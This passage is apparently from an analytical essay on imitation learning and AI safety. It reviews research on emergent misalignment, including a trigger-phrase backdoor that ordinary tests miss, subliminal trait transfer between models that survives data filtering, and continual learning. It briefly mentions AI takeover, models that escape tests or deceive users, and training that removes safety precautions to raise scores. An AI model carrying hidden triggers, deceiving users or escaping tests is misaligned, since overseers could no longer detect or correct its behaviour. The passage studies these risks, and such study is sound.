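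Wei Dai also doubted that accurate imitation would arrive in time. An imitator has to reproduce many details of human behaviour, including habits and biases that are useless for the task, because nobody knows which details are safe to leave out. An agent that pursues a goal can ignore whatever doesn't affect the goal, so developers might be able to build a dangerous agent well before a safe imitator.

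Cohen replied that an agent capable of taking over the world would also need a very good model of people to predict how they would resist. He also thought moderate errors about human values would do little harm in an imitator, because a system that cared nothing for human life would be a wildly inaccurate model of a person. In his view, an imitator would have to be very unlike a human to organise a rebellion when everyone involved was fairly content.

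### Do imitators stay within their demonstrations?

Experiments on language models show that imitation can change behaviour far outside the task in the demonstrations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

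On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were harmful or hostile to people, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself. The researchers also trained a version that gave hostile answers only when the request contained a particular phrase, so ordinary tests would have missed the change.

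Later work found the same effect with other data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the training strengthened an internal pattern associated with morally dubious characters. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. The version of the original study published in *Nature* in 2026 reported rates as high as 50% for some models.

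One way to read these results is that the models imitated too well. A person who secretly puts security flaws into a stranger's code is probably malicious in other ways, so a model that predicts that person well would act maliciously in other ways too. The model would then still be behaving like a human, which fits Cohen and Hutter's argument, since even a malicious human has never taken over the world. But this reading undermines the hope that an imitator would do only what its demonstrations show.

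However, the researchers chose the demonstrations because they were harmful, and GPT-4o had gone through reinforcement learning before the experiment. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often a model trained on normal human work would turn hostile.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) report an odder effect. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing everything except numbers, they trained a second copy of the original model, the student, to imitate 10,000 of these sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

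Harmful traits spread the same way. When the teacher was a model made hostile by training on insecure code, the student gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. This happened even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect mostly appeared only when teacher and student started from the same model, and some simple mathematics suggests why. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount δ, and the matrix J describes how the outputs on the training data respond to small changes in the parameters. The outputs then differ by about Jδ. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap between that step and δ is

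δᵀ(JᵀJδ) = ‖Jδ‖²

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. The parameters also determine which animal the model prefers, so that preference can change too.

Schrodi and colleagues later found that the transfer depends on a small number of tokens, where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

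A person shares no parameters with a neural network, so this mechanism doesn't apply to imitation of humans. It matters when developers train a model on text written by an earlier version of the same model. It could also matter for Christiano's scheme in which each new AI imitates a person who works with the previous AI, because part of what the new AI copies would come from the previous one.

The behaviour of the leading systems of 2026 doesn't settle the question either, because they were also trained with reinforcement learning. If one of them breaks out of a test or deceives its users, that may show that reinforcement learning is dangerous, but it isn't evidence about pure imitation.

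### Can an imitator keep learning?

People get better at their work over the years, so a faithful imitator should too. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. A language model can use what a user tells it within a conversation, but its parameters don't change, and it usually starts the next conversation from the same point.

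Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that imitation can't give a model the ability to keep learning. He imagines a program that learns to play the video game *Breakout* from scratch. It changes its own parameters after each step, and over a million steps it becomes an expert. Developers record the whole process and train a language-model-style network to predict the program's next move. They then freeze the network's parameters and have it play.

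The network may imitate the program at any level of skill. But to imitate the program's improvement, it would have to reproduce a million changes to another system's parameters without changing its own. Byrnes thinks that is impossible in practice. An ideal predictor could do it because it considers every possible program, including the learning program, but a real network is limited to the calculations its fixed design allows.

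Byrnes makes the same point about a man called Joe who spends a month studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today and as he would be after the month. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate how Joe learns during the month, at least in a way that would extend to years of work on a subject nobody has written about.

Several people commenting on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* objected that a language model can write notes to itself. It could explain a new idea in simple terms, read the explanation later and build on it, much as people do. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed is given a linear algebra textbook. Each idea in the book depends on earlier ones, and the model would have to make sense of all of them again for every word it writes, with only a limited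 number of steps each time. Its own notes would only add to the text it has to work through in this way. He predicts that it couldn't make progress on problems the book doesn't answer.

Byrnes's critics replied that reading its own explanations could gradually make a model better at using the ideas in them, and that training might teach it to write better explanations. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has tested this. Both sides agree that current models are bad at this sort of learning, but they disagree about whether larger models of the same kind could do it.

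Whether an imitator can keep learning matters for safety because developers will want systems that do, even if imitation can't produce them. Suppose they train an imitator on a careful engineer, then improve it further by rewarding it for engines that do well in tests. At first it will take the engineer's precautions. If some of those precautions lower the test scores, the new training will remove them. The system would then be partly an imitator and partly a product of reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter's argument would no longer cover it.

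Supporters of imitation hope to avoid this by having the system imitate human learning as well. Its parameters would keep changing, but so that its later behaviour matched that of a person who had the same experiences. Byrnes objects that the only practical way to find out what a learning process does over millions of steps is to run it, so the developers would already need the right one. They could in principle search for the learning process that best matches a person, but Byrnes notes that even ambitious searches of this kind have covered only about 100 bits of possible variation, far less than it takes to write down a learning algorithm.
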